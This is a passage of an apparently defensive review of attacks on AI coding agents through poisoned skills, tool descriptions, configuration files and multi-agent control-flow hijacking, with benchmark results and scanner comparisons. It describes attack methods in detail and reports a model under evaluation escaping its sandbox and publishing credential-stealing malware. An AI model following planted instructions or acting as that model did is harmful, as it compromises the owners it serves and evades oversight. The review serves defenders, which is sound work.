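An attacker can also bypass the registry and leave instructions where an agent will find them. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security described a file in a Downloads folder that contained instructions for Codex to install a malicious package. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes the file as a lure, which means the attack depended on Codex reading it and acting on it. The owner never chose to install the file, so this is a supply-chain attack only because the instructions led to a malicious package. Blocking packages from unapproved sources would protect the owner even if the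 agent followed the instructions.

Planted files are more dangerous when an agent loads them as configuration. NVIDIA demonstrated that a malicious software package could redirect Codex by altering AGENTS.md. The attacker must already be able to run code on the machine, so the attack adds little initial access. It does give the attacker influence over the agent's later work, including the summary of changes that the owner reads.

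Criminals have used configuration files in a similar way. Trent reports that malware from the Shai-Hulud family, self-copying programs that spread through software packages, adds commands to Claude Code's settings that run whenever a session starts. The settings are outside the package, so the commands remain after the owner uninstalls it. In June 2026, attackers in another campaign, Miasma, used a contributor's compromised account to plant such files in Microsoft's GitHub repositories. Falcon Internet, a hosting company reporting second-hand, says 73 repositories were affected. Google Cloud now urges defenders to analyse what agent instructions and settings mean, as well as scan source code.

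### Malware that puts the victim's agents to work

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software, on npm. Like ordinary malware, the package ran on installation, but it also looked for coding agents on the victim's machine, such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI. It started them with their permission checks turned off and asked them to search for files that might hold secrets. The malware then posted the results in public repositories on the victims' own GitHub accounts, where security researchers found more than 2,000 distinct secrets. npm removed the malicious versions within hours and GitHub took down the repositories, but victims still had to replace every exposed password and key.

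Using an agent for the search helps the attacker evade scanners that look for known malicious code, because the request is in plain language. Pillar Security describes a later attack of the same type, in which an attacking agent broke into the release process for Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. The agent then published a malicious editor extension that started Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro with the broadest permissions available and asked them to collect SSH keys and other secrets.

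Mandiant, a security company, investigated an attack with well-documented damage at a software provider in September 2026. According to Trent, the attacker took over an employee's active session with a coding assistant, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package from PyPI, the main registry for Python code. Once installed, the package stole source code and GitHub credentials. The attacker then released the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread across roughly 100 of the company's internal repositories and poisoned one of its own packages, causing a second infection.

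In one case, the attacker was an AI agent being tested. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the real internet during a security evaluation whose isolation had failed. Trent reports that the model found setup instructions naming a Python package that didn't exist, so it created the package with code to steal credentials and published it on PyPI. The model wrote in its reasoning that publishing real malware would be wrong, but it continued because it believed it was in a simulation. PyPI's own defences removed the package after about an hour.

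### Downloads, installs and victims

Reports of these cases often feature a large number, but the numbers count different things.

| Case | Attacker | Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned skills on skills.sh | Criminals | 1.7 million | Installs of one family of skills, including repeat installs | TechRadar |
| codexui-android | Criminals | Over 29,000 a week | Downloads | Dataconomy |
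| Skill with a changing web page | AIR, as a demonstration | About 26,000 | Agents that AIR says it reached | The Hacker News |
| Claude Code extension | Criminals | At most 5,000 | Users who may have received a malicious copy | Cursor |
| Poisoned PyPI package and worm | Criminals | About 100 | Infected repositories at one company | Trent |
| Package published by Mythos 5 | An AI model under test | 15 | Real systems that ran the package | Trent |

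The largest figure, 1.7 million installs of the cloned skills, is the weakest measure of how many people were harmed, a number Zenity could not provide. It may include installs from before the skills became malicious, and one person or automated system can install the same skill many times.

AIR's figure is more useful to defenders because the script reported back each time it ran. If the figure is right, it counts agents that followed the instructions, not just people who downloaded a file. But AIR is the only source for it, and The Hacker News points out that the firm was launching its own skill marketplace. The method is better established than the figure, since Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

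A low download count does not mean that a package did little harm. Mythos 5's package ran on only 15 systems, but all were real machines that executed hostile code. One belonged to a security company whose scanner had picked up the package. The code stole the scanner's credentials, and the model used them to reach further systems.

### How many skills are malicious

Registry studies estimate what share of the skills on offer is malicious. Their estimates range from about one in 50 to one in several thousand.

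Snyk's ToxicSkills study, published as *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), analysed 3,984 skills from major marketplaces and confirmed 76 malicious payloads, such as back doors and code for stealing passwords. If each payload came from a different skill, 1.9% of the sample was malicious. News reports more often cite Snyk's figure of 13.4%, which is the share of skills with at least one critical security problem. That share could include non-malicious skills whose authors carelessly left a password in them.

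The academic study *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* covered nearly 100,000 skills and confirmed from their behavior that 157, or about 0.16%, were malicious. Trent reports that one attacker, who used a template to impersonate well-known brands, was responsible for more than half of them. Without that attacker, the share would have been below 0.08%. A registry's measured rate can therefore double if researchers sample it after a single campaign rather than before.

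The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public repositories in the first half of 2026. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in that period, and the number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000. These increases don't establish that skills became more dangerous on average, because the number of skills was also growing quickly. Jia and colleagues report that public skills grew ninefold in three months.

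| Study | Skills examined | What counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious payload | 76 | 1.9% |
| The same study | 3,984 | At least one critical security problem | About 534 | 13.4% |
| *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* | Nearly 100,000 | Malicious behaviour that the researchers confirmed | 157 | About 0.16% |
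| ESET, as told by Palmer | 900,000 | Blocked as malicious | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| ESET, as told by Palmer | 900,000 | Suspicious | Over 25,000 | About 2.8% |
| Jia and colleagues | 1,434,046 | Match to a publicly reported malicious skill, including through another skill | 194 | About 0.01% |

Much of the spread comes from differing definitions of "malicious". Jia and colleagues looked only for skills that security companies had already named in public reports, so their total leaves out any that had gone undetected. Their sample was also broader because it came from SkillsMP, an index of skill files in public GitHub repositories. Many of those files are probably personal projects that no attacker would bother to imitate. Snyk took a much smaller sample from busy marketplaces, in the same week that VirusTotal was writing about attacks on ClawHub.

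Automated scanners add to the confusion because they often flag harmless material. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran an NVIDIA scanner over the 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at their company, Workloft. The scanner gave 276 warnings of high or critical severity. Alfred and Bob read them all and found seven accurate warnings and no malicious components. Many false alarms came from documentation, and some came from security tools that contained the patterns they were meant to block. Different scanners also give conflicting results, so Koc, Erichsen and colleagues assembled a dataset of 67,453 OpenClaw skills in *ClawHub Security Signals* to study the disagreements.

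VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) refers to an analysis of 35,878 skills that the service had published earlier in October 2026, as Part III of its series on OpenClaw skills. People had submitted those skills to VirusTotal for scanning. People are more likely to submit skills they suspect, so the share of malicious skills in the collection would be a poor estimate of the share in a registry.

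An owner's estimated risk depends heavily on which figure is used. If the online shop picked 20 skills at random, its chance of getting at least one malicious skill would be about 32% at Snyk's rate of 1.9% (1 − 0.981<sup>20</sup>) and about 3% at the academic study's rate of 0.16%. Both estimates assume random choice, but owners search, follow recommendations and favour popular skills, and attackers design their fakes for people who choose that way.

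### Risks that arrive through other skills

All these counts are based mainly on each skill's own files, but a skill may also rely on other skills, software packages and outside services. Jia and colleagues built a tool to trace these dependencies, which skill authors often mention only in ordinary sentences. On 500 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, the tool found 98% of the dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were correct.

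The team then ran it on the full 1.43 million skills. About 37% depended directly on at least one other skill, package or service, but only 1.4% had a field that could formally declare a dependency. Just 20% stated a version number, which makes pinning difficult. Names were also unreliable, since 59% of skills shared a name with at least one other skill, usually one with different contents.

A skill with few direct dependencies can have many indirect ones. A skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 listed three other skills and no packages, but it drew in 1,754 packages through those skills. That case is extreme, since the median skill added few indirect dependencies. Still, 22% of the skills with dependencies got packages only through other skills, so someone who reads one of them before installing it won't see any of those packages.

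Known malicious skills also spread this way, but rarely. In the study's data, 194 skills had any link to a known malicious skill, and for 26 of them, or about one in 55,000 of all skills studied, the link ran only through another skill. One sentence in the study states that 13.40% of skills inherit a publicly reported malicious signal purely through dependencies, but that percentage is the 26 as a share of the 194. Its match with Snyk's 13.4% is a coincidence.

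Warning signs were more common than known malware. The tool linked 6,097 skills to text that resembled an instruction to download and run outside code. In 64% of them, the text appeared only in a dependency, which supports inspecting a skill's dependencies. But the tool found the text by matching patterns, and a match can have an innocent explanation, as in the Workloft scan, so the matches don't show that all these skills were dangerous.

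### From malicious skills to actual harm

Even a perfect count of malicious skills in a registry would not show how often they cause harm. For a skill to cause harm, someone has to install it, the agent has to load it for a task, the model has to follow its instructions, and the machine has to allow the action. A malicious skill may sit unused for months if no task calls for it, whereas a malicious editor extension can start running without any decision by the model.

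None of the registry studies followed skills through all these steps. That would take records from the machines where agents run, including those where nothing went wrong, and companies seldom publish them. The incident reports do cover actual attacks, but only ones that somebody noticed. Malware that posts passwords in public repositories gets attention within hours, but a tool server that quietly copies emails could go unnoticed for a long time.

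The incidents and counts show that criminals attack agents through installed components and that some of these attacks cause damage. They aren't enough to estimate how many installed components cause harm or to conclude that the risk per installation is rising.

### Public cases of attacks between agents

Attacks that depend on interaction between agents are much harder to find in public reports. OWASP cited no incident for its entries on insecure messages and cascading failures, and none of the cases above clearly fits the definition of a multi-agent attack.

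The closest case is the campaign that later hit Trivy. Pillar Security reports that the attacking agent found a repository where Claude Code reviewed proposed changes. The agent replaced the project's configuration file with instructions meant to make Claude Code assist the attack. Claude Code identified the attempt and refused within 82 seconds. Pillar Security describes this as the only defence in the campaign that stopped an attack as it happened.

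One agent attacked another, but the attempt probably didn't depend on the attacker being an agent. A person could have planted the same file, and Claude Code would have read the same words. The test that Yang and colleagues propose would classify this as a machine-written attack on a single agent. Claude Code's refusal is also only one case from one product, so it is weak evidence of how reviewers in general would respond.

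VirusTotal's list of techniques in real OpenClaw skills includes what it calls semantic worms, which spread through language. A skill that got one agent to pass it to another would be a multi-agent attack, but finding one in a registry doesn't show that it spread, and the available measurements of spread come from experiments. The Shai-Hulud worm did spread inside the company that Mandiant investigated. The coding assistant played a part in the first infection, but the worm moved between code repositories and didn't need one agent to persuade another.

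Attackers may have had little reason to try anything more elaborate while a poisoned skill or package works so well. More elaborate attacks may also be happening without anyone recognising them. In the shop's team, for example, the coder's log would show only a normal request from the orchestrator, so an investigator could easily blame the damage on a mistake by the coder.

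## Controlled tests of poisoned tools and skills

In a laboratory, researchers can poison a component themselves, give an agent the same job many times and count how often the attack succeeds once the agent has loaded the component. This success rate can't be determined from incident reports.

### How the tests work

Suppose a tester wants to know whether the shop's coder would obey a tampered version of its database skill. The tester first decides how much the imagined attacker controls, which might be one line of the skill's instructions, its description or a whole script. The tester then prepares a clean and a poisoned version of the skill, and an ordinary task that gives the coder a reason to load it, such as adding the second currency. The run with the clean version is the matched control. If the coder deletes files in that run too, the deletions can't be attributed to the poisoned content.

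The tester must also define a successful attack, and researchers differ on the definition. Some record only the tool call the model tries to make. Others let the call run in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no outside damage, and look for a changed file or an outgoing message. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) counted a run as a success if the agent either ran the harmful command or showed that it intended to. That definition will tend to produce higher success rates than one that requires damage.

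A scoring program can also make the same error every time. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines how a fully reproducible test of tool servers can report an outcome that depends partly on the case's label. For example, if a program marks a run as compromised because the case file lists the tool as poisoned, the score will be high whatever the agent did.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,348 test cases built from 45 real tool servers with 353 tools. In each case, the researchers added a poisoned tool to the list the model sees and then made a harmless request. The poisoned tool's description contained instructions to misuse one of the server's genuine tools, for example by reading a private key before creating a file. The model never had to call the poisoned tool, so a log would show only calls to tools the owner trusts.

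The test covered 20 model settings, all from 2025 or earlier. On average, 36.5% of valid replies contained the harmful call. The rate was highest for o1-mini, at 72.8%, and lowest for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning switched off, at 5.1%. Models that resisted mostly ignored the planted instruction rather than refusing it, and some of them may have been too weak to follow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but in less than 3% of cases. Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-8b's rate of harmful calls from 14.0% to 41.8%.

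Wang and colleagues also moved attacks from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of hostile tool results, into tool descriptions. These attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8b with reasoning. A tester who reuses old attacks this way could therefore conclude that tool descriptions are safe when the attacks are just poorly suited to tool descriptions.

MCPTox evaluates agents only up to the tool call, but Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, let the attack run and checked the sandbox for its effects. Their benchmark, MCP-TDP, has 32 cases in six risk categories: running commands, injecting code, leaking sensitive information, abusing outside communication, misusing files and bypassing permissions. They ran each of eight models on every case five times. Attacks succeeded about 88% of the time on average, with rates from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. The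 agents usually finished the user's task as well, so the user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

Four models appear in both benchmarks, with very different results.

| Model | Harmful tool call (MCPTox) | Harmful effect in the sandbox (MCP-TDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | 89.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.5% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.9% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 58.5% with reasoning, 23.7% without | 72.3% |

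Part of the gap comes from the scoring. MCPTox counts an attack as failed if the model calls the poisoned tool instead of a genuine one, whereas MCP-TDP counts any run that leaves the expected damage as a success. The two also use different test cases, so neither column gives the models' true vulnerability.

Liu and colleagues also compared tools that were hostile from the start with trusted tools whose descriptions an attacker later altered. Attacks succeeded 82.8% of the time with the hostile tools and 95.2% with the altered ones. The researchers suggest that models scrutinise familiar tools less. That may be right, but the two sets of tests used different tools and differently worded instructions. The researchers also reset the sandbox before each test, so the agent had no history with the "trusted" tool and never saw it change. A cleaner test would put identical text in a new tool and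 an established one.

All eight models are now old. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) covers newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the agent systems Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. An AI judge scored how severe the harm was in each run. Attacks through MCP had the highest average score, but most categories had averages in the range for harmful behaviour that failed or only partly succeeded. This is some evidence that success rates near 100% no longer hold, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

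The choice of agent system seems to matter less for safety than the choice of model. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises earlier work on poisoned tools, which found significant differences between models but not between the frameworks around them. However, the agent system can affect how useful a model remains under attack. In *EvoRiskBench*, Opus 5 completed 73% of its legitimate tasks in Claude Code but 30% in OpenClaw and 27% in Codex.

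### Whether agents obey a hostile skill

Since a skill consists of instructions, an agent has to work out which of them belong to the job. Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skill-Inject* with 202 pairs of a planted instruction and a user's task, spread over 23 skills. In 76 pairs the instruction was plainly harmful, such as deleting the user's files. In the other 126, whether it was harmful depended on context. For example, copying every document to an outside server could be theft or the company's backup policy.

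For the ambiguous cases, the researchers varied the system prompt so that it gave no policy, permitted the action or forbade it. The right answer for the same skill therefore changed with the prompt, which makes this a better test than one where refusing is always correct.

With no policy, the agents carried out the ambiguous instruction in 41.0% of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 79.0% with Gemini 3 Flash, and the other models fell in between. A reasonable assistant might have done the same, so these cases aren't clear failures. The results with explicit policies are easier to interpret. Averaged over GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-mini, the rate was 46.8% with no policy, 26.1% when the policy forbade the action and 43.1% when it allowed it. A written prohibition therefore stopped many of the attacks, but far from all. Even explicit permission lowered the rate slightly, perhaps because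 any mention of security made the models more cautious.

The models differed more on the plainly harmful instructions. Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5% of them, Opus 4.5 15.9%, GPT-5.2 18.3%, Sonnet 4.5 46.3% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini 68.3%. Model size did not predict the results, since the smallest Claude model did best. GPT-5.2 obeyed 38.9% of the instructions at least once when each was tried in five different places in the file. That figure comes from a smaller set of instructions and a different judge, so the increase from 18.3% is approximate. Changing the user's task made little difference.

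Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker could write to a skill's scripts or description, which a reviewer who reads only the main instructions would miss. Ambiguous attacks succeeded 71.8% of the time when the harmful part was in a script, often because the model ran the script without reading it, compared with 53.8% when it was in the skill's main text. The agent loads skill descriptions at the start of every session, and with a prohibition in place, control of the description raised the average success rate for the three models from 26.1% to 43.7%.

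An agent can fail to notice an attack and still avoid damage. *SkillsMetric* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which agents ran malicious skills in a sandbox that held fake credentials. Claude Opus 4.6 showed awareness of a security problem in 69.3% of 150 runs and leaked the credentials once. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed awareness in 29.6% of its runs and leaked them in 12 of 236. Counting every unnoticed attack as successful would make either model look much worse. The two models faced different sets of skills, so the comparison is rough.

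Attackers can have a language model write the hostile skill, and which model they use seems to make little difference. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* tested skills written by six models on two agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, in more than 5,600 runs. The attack's success depended mainly on which agent read the skill.

### Whether scanners recognise a malicious skill

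Testing a scanner requires skills already known to be malicious or safe, and the skills that criminals have published are a poor sample. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 of these criminal skills. More than 86% delivered malware, mostly through a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 81% of the 703.

The researchers therefore generated more malicious skills, using a language model with its refusals removed to write malicious versions of harmless ones. These covered 108 combinations of attack type, harmful behaviour and hiding place. A coding agent then loaded each skill in a sandbox while monitoring software recorded file, process and network activity. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed this check. These and 27 samples from the scanners' own test suites bring the benchmark to 3,944 malicious skills. It also includes 4,000 popular skills from ClawHub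 as the benign set.

The check is strong for harmful code, which leaves traces a program can match. It is weaker for skills that contain only harmful instructions, because a second model judged the agent's reply. That judge also counted a skill as confirmed if the agent spotted the instruction and refused it. "Confirmed by running" therefore means that the malicious content was present and the agent reacted to it, but not always that the attack worked.

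Guo and colleagues ran 12 scanner configurations on the full set. The last column below is a calculation from their results that assumes 1.9% of a registry's skills are malicious, the share in Snyk's sample.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Share of alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 8% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 5% |
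| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 10% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% | 7% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 21% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 81% |

An owner who used the most sensitive scanner would have to read about 13 flagged skills to find one bad one. At the academic study's rate of 0.16%, the owner would have to read about 150. These numbers may be somewhat too high, because Guo and colleagues took the benign skills from those that had passed ClawHub's screening and didn't confirm each one by hand, so a few of the skills counted as false alarms may be bad.

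Scanners that use a language model catch more harmful skills because they compare what a skill does with what it is supposed to do. They also flag more harmless skills, since many harmless skills download helpers or ask for passwords. Most scanners have more trouble detecting harmful instructions than harmful code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of skills with harmful code but 74.8% of those with harmful instructions. Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the skills with harmful instructions, although the study's abstract describes the strongest scanner as collapsing on such attacks.

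The choice of test set can reverse the ranking. On the 703 published skills alone, VirusTotal caught 87.9%, because it recognises the malware most of them deliver, while AI-Infra-Guard dropped to 74.0%. VirusTotal is therefore a reasonable choice for an owner worried about the attacks of early 2026, but a bad one against attackers who rely on instructions.

Guo and colleagues also tried ordinary package scanners and prompt-injection filters, separately and in pairs. Pairs that raised an alarm when either tool did could catch nearly every malicious skill, but they also flagged most benign ones. Requiring both tools to agree usually removed the false alarms, along with most of the detections. Package scanners check only a skill's code and prompt-injection filters check only its instructions, but the harm often lies in a mismatch between the two.

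A fixed benchmark can't measure how well a scanner detects attacks by someone who is trying to evade it. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes two skills the company built to perform openly malicious actions, and audits reported both as safe.

### How a skill's text affects search, selection and review

Before an agent can follow a skill, the skill must pass the registry's review, appear in a search and be chosen over competing skills. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (Saha, Faghih and Feizi, 2026) studied these stages with 100 popular ClawHub skills, changing only the text of the main instruction file.

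To test search, the researchers added a short passage to a skill, which a program had tuned to match likely queries. With one of OpenAI's search models, the altered skill scored higher than its original in 86% of cases. Against 20 skills from the same category, it reached the top ten 80% of the time and the top three 56% of the time. The top-three result is stronger evidence, because random placement would put a skill in the top three only around 15% of the time, but in the top ten about half the time.

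Download counts offered some protection. In a copy of ClawHub's ranking formula, an altered skill with no downloads outranked a newly published original in 94% of cases at launch but in only 40% an hour later. An altered skill with an average number of downloads outranked the original in 74% of cases.

To test selection, Saha and colleagues offered an agent two skills that did the same thing, but one had an extra sentence in its description that praised it or urged the agent to use it. Across GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B, with 2,000 trials each, the agents chose the embellished skill 77.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected without bias. Neither skill was malicious, so the test measures how easily advertising sways an agent but doesn't show whether the agent would go on to do harm.

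The researchers built a local copy of ClawHub's review process, which combines fixed rules, a language model and VirusTotal. They planted harmful instructions in 47 clean skills to make 94 malicious ones. The process rated none of the 94 as clean, but it rated about 32% as suspicious, and under a policy like ClawHub's, suspicious skills stay available with a warning. When the researchers disguised the instructions, between 36.5% and 100% of the skills avoided a blocking verdict, depending on the method. They recommend that registries review every file in full and treat suspicious verdicts more strictly.

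Multiplying these rates by the success rates in *Skill-Inject* would not give a reliable estimate of an attacker's overall chances, because the stages aren't independent. Saha and colleagues recorded the reviewers' verdicts but did not measure whether an agent would still follow the disguised instructions. Guo and colleagues have some evidence of a trade-off, in which hiding an instruction better may also hide it from the agent. Their sandbox check confirmed 89.7% of the generated skills whose whole apparent purpose served the planted instruction, but only 62.5% of those that concealed it in the text.

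### Skills that are harmful only in combination

Every test so far judges components one at a time. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that spread the harm over several skills. In one example, an agent reviews a patient's prescriptions with three skills. The first gives less weight to drugs the patient recently stopped taking, the second lowers the severity of any interaction with them, and the third leaves low-priority alerts out of the summary. Each change has a plausible clinical reason, but together they can keep the doctor from seeing a dangerous drug interaction.

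The researchers count a set of altered skills as such an attack only if each skill passes review by itself, the set causes harm on a realistic request, and restoring any one skill removes the harm. The third condition builds a matched control into the definition, much like the test that Yang and colleagues propose for links between agents. These are not multi-agent attacks, however, because a single agent runs all the skills and the effect passes through its context.

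Five agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed the attacks, altered real ClawHub skills, submitted each altered skill to a scanner and tested the results. Three human experts then checked every candidate case, and the benchmark includes the 213 on which all three agreed. The cases use 3.25 skills on average.

Across eight models in OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex, these attacks succeeded 89.4% of the time. They succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6 (76.5%) and GPT-5.4 (80.6%). Switching agent systems changed the rate for any one model by less than six percentage points. The benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked at least once, because the researchers discarded the failures while building it. A working combination usually carries over to other models, but a newly invented one would succeed less often.

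Zhu and colleagues tested the third condition on combinations of three skills. The attacks still succeeded 13% to 18% of the time after they restored one skill, and less than 10% of the time after they restored two. So the harm depended heavily on the combination, though not as completely as the definition requires.

Scanners flagged the altered skills only slightly more often than the originals, even when they examined the whole set together. Defences that watch the agent while it works also missed most of the attacks. The benchmark's design explains part of the scanners' failure, because a skill had to pass one of them to be included. The main reason is probably that there was little to find. The agent broke no access rule in the prescription example, and each change was one an honest developer might make.

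The researchers then tried a scanner that describes what each skill does, works out what the skills would do together, and describes a situation in which that would be unsafe. Against chains like the prescription example, where each skill builds on the last, the scanner reduced the share of missed attacks by more than 30 percentage points. It helped less when the harm came from separate fragments that were combined only in the final answer. This method also takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of skills.

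The attacker in this study controls every skill in the chain. That could happen if an owner installs a whole suite from one vendor, but nobody knows how often it does.

### What the defences guarantee

A component that passes a scan may still be poisoned. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026), scans of tool descriptions rejected fewer than half of the test scenarios. Language models did better as reviewers in *Skill-Inject*, where they approved 88% to 99% of untouched skills and rejected most of the poisoned ones. But most models still rejected skills whose unusual instructions the owner had explicitly allowed, so a company with its own backup server would regularly have to overrule them.

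There is less evidence on filters that run alongside the agent. Liu and colleagues tested one such filter with two models. It reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 99.7% to 84.4%, while the rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98.0% to 99.8%. They conclude that such filters can backfire, but with 160 runs per model, the rise on Gemini amounts to about three runs, so it is safer to conclude that the filter didn't help much.

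*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* recommends signing tool definitions, storing a hash of each description at first use, and asking the owner to approve any change. A digital signature shows who published a definition and whether it has changed since, while a stored hash shows only whether it has changed. These checks would detect an attacker rewriting a trusted tool's description. They would miss a tool that was already malicious when the owner first connected it, or a developer who turns malicious, as with postmark-mcp, because that developer could sign the bad update too. Every honest update would also raise an alert, and none of these benchmarks measured how many alerts owners would read before they started approving them all.

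With declared permissions, a skill lists the access it needs, such as reading one folder, and the system refuses anything else. Schmotz and colleagues recommend this, as well as checking whether each risky action suits the task, but they tested neither. The protection depends on how narrow the list is. The shop's database skill needs permission to change orders, so a tampered version could delete them without exceeding its permissions.

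*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a tool that tries to prove that a skill stays within its declared permissions. It uses abstract interpretation, a method that examines the skill without running it and deliberately overestimates what it could do. The tool rates the skill's possible access to each resource as none, read, write or admin. If the overestimate stays within the declared permissions, the real behaviour must too. The proof covers only the kinds of behaviour that the tool models, and it can't show that the permitted behaviour is harmless.

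Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 generated skills, half of them malicious. It caught 250 of the 270 malicious skills (92.6%) and raised no false alarms. Pattern matching alone caught all 250, and an additional analysis of how information flows through a skill found no others. The tool missed all eight cases of dependency confusion, where a public package takes the name of a private one, because detecting these requires registry data that the skill's files don't contain. Bhardwaj acknowledges that the proof doesn't guarantee an absence of false alarms. A method that overestimates what a skill can do should, if anything, raise more of them. The benign skills were artificially clean, and real ones that run commands and use the network would be a harder test.

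A sandbox limits the damage from a bad component whether or not anyone recognises it. If the coder's machine holds no passwords and can't reach outside addresses, a poisoned skill can't send passwords out from it. This protection lasts only as long as the isolation holds, and the isolation failed in the Mythos 5 evaluation. A tight sandbox also blocks legitimate skills that need the network. These studies used sandboxes to contain their experiments and didn't compare agents with and without one, so they don't measure how much a sandbox reduces attacks. A sandbox also wouldn't have helped with the prescriptions, where the damage was a misleading summary that the agent was allowed to write.

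An agent that fails to block an attack might still be able to repair the damage. Liu and colleagues saw some DeepSeek and Claude agents notice an unwanted change after the attack and undo it. They describe examples without giving a rate. Repair is also limited to reversible changes, such as a deleted file, since an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

### What the benchmarks leave out

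None of these benchmarks follows a component over time. The "altered later" cases in MCP-TDP are already hostile when the session begins, and the skill benchmarks use fixed files. Real attackers have waited for a component to gain users before changing it. To test this attack, a benchmark would have to run the agent with a clean version of the component, replace it with a hostile version between sessions, and record whether the agent, its software or the owner noticed.

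Most of the tests also start after installation, so they skip the point at which an owner could refuse the tool or skill. Saha and colleagues studied search and selection, but they used a copy of one registry's ranking and a choice between two near-identical skills. None of the researchers observed people choosing from a real registry, where reputation and a colleague's advice matter a lot. Agents may also ask the owner before taking a risky step, and a success rate measured without a person present can't show how often that person would approve.

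The attacks were mostly generic. Wang and colleagues did not optimise theirs against any particular defence, and Schmotz and colleagues note that a real attacker could do better by tailoring the text to one task and model. However, most of the tested models are at least two generations old. *EvoRiskBench* tested the most recent ones, but no study included the strongest public models of December 2026. The exact percentages for older models are therefore a poor guide for an owner choosing an agent now.

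Finally, each experiment examines only the agent that loaded the component. In the shop's team, the coder's output goes on to a reviewer and an orchestrator, which might catch the damage or might accept the coder's report and act on it.

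## Laboratory experiments on attacks that pass between agents

An experiment with several agents does not necessarily produce a multi-agent result. Yang and colleagues test for this by cutting the link between agents and seeing what changes, and they sort results into four classes.

| Class | Without the link between agents | Example in the shop's team |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The result stays much the same | The researcher leaks private details in a web search |
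| Amplified by interaction | The attack still works, but is less likely, spreads less, ends sooner or does less damage | A false fact misleads the researcher, and shared notes carry it to the coder |
| Created by combination | The attack stops working | The researcher relays a planted command to the coder, the only agent that can run it |
| Structurally multi-agent | The question no longer makes sense | Two agents collude on a change that needs two independent approvals |

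They add that an ordinary drop in accuracy is a security failure only if it breaks a stated protection. Few experimenters remove an agent or a link to see what changes, so placing a result in one of these classes often takes some judgement.

### How a web page can redirect a team

An orchestrator decides which agent acts next from what the other agents report. Their reports contain content, such as the text of a page, and also news about the work itself, such as error messages and notes that a task is finished. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, showed that an attacker can forge the news about the work and so choose which agent acts next. They call this control-flow hijacking. In the shop's team, it would go like this:

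1. The orchestrator asks the researcher to read a page about exchange rates, which an attacker controls.
2. Instead of giving an order, the page imitates a technical error. According to the fake error, the content will open only after somebody runs a certain file.
3. The researcher cannot run files, so it reports the problem to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator takes the report as reliable news about the task and looks for a way round the obstacle. It asks the coder to run the file.
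5. The coder receives a normal request from the agent it normally works for, and runs the attacker's program.

The researcher only describes an obstacle here, as the owner would want, and never follows a planted order. Security engineers call the coder in this situation a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority for someone who has none.

Triedman and colleagues attacked teams of agents built with three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. The researchers ran each variant ten times and counted a run as a success if the team tried to execute the attacker's program, which they had replaced with a harmless marker. With a hostile web page, the reported average success rate across models was between 45% and 64%, depending on the orchestrator. Plain averages of the published figures for each model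 are sometimes higher, up to about 77%. Ordinary injections from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time.

The contrast was clearest for GPT-4o, which never ran the malicious program when a user asked directly, while teams of agents built on it did so in 58% to 90% of the runs with the hostile page.

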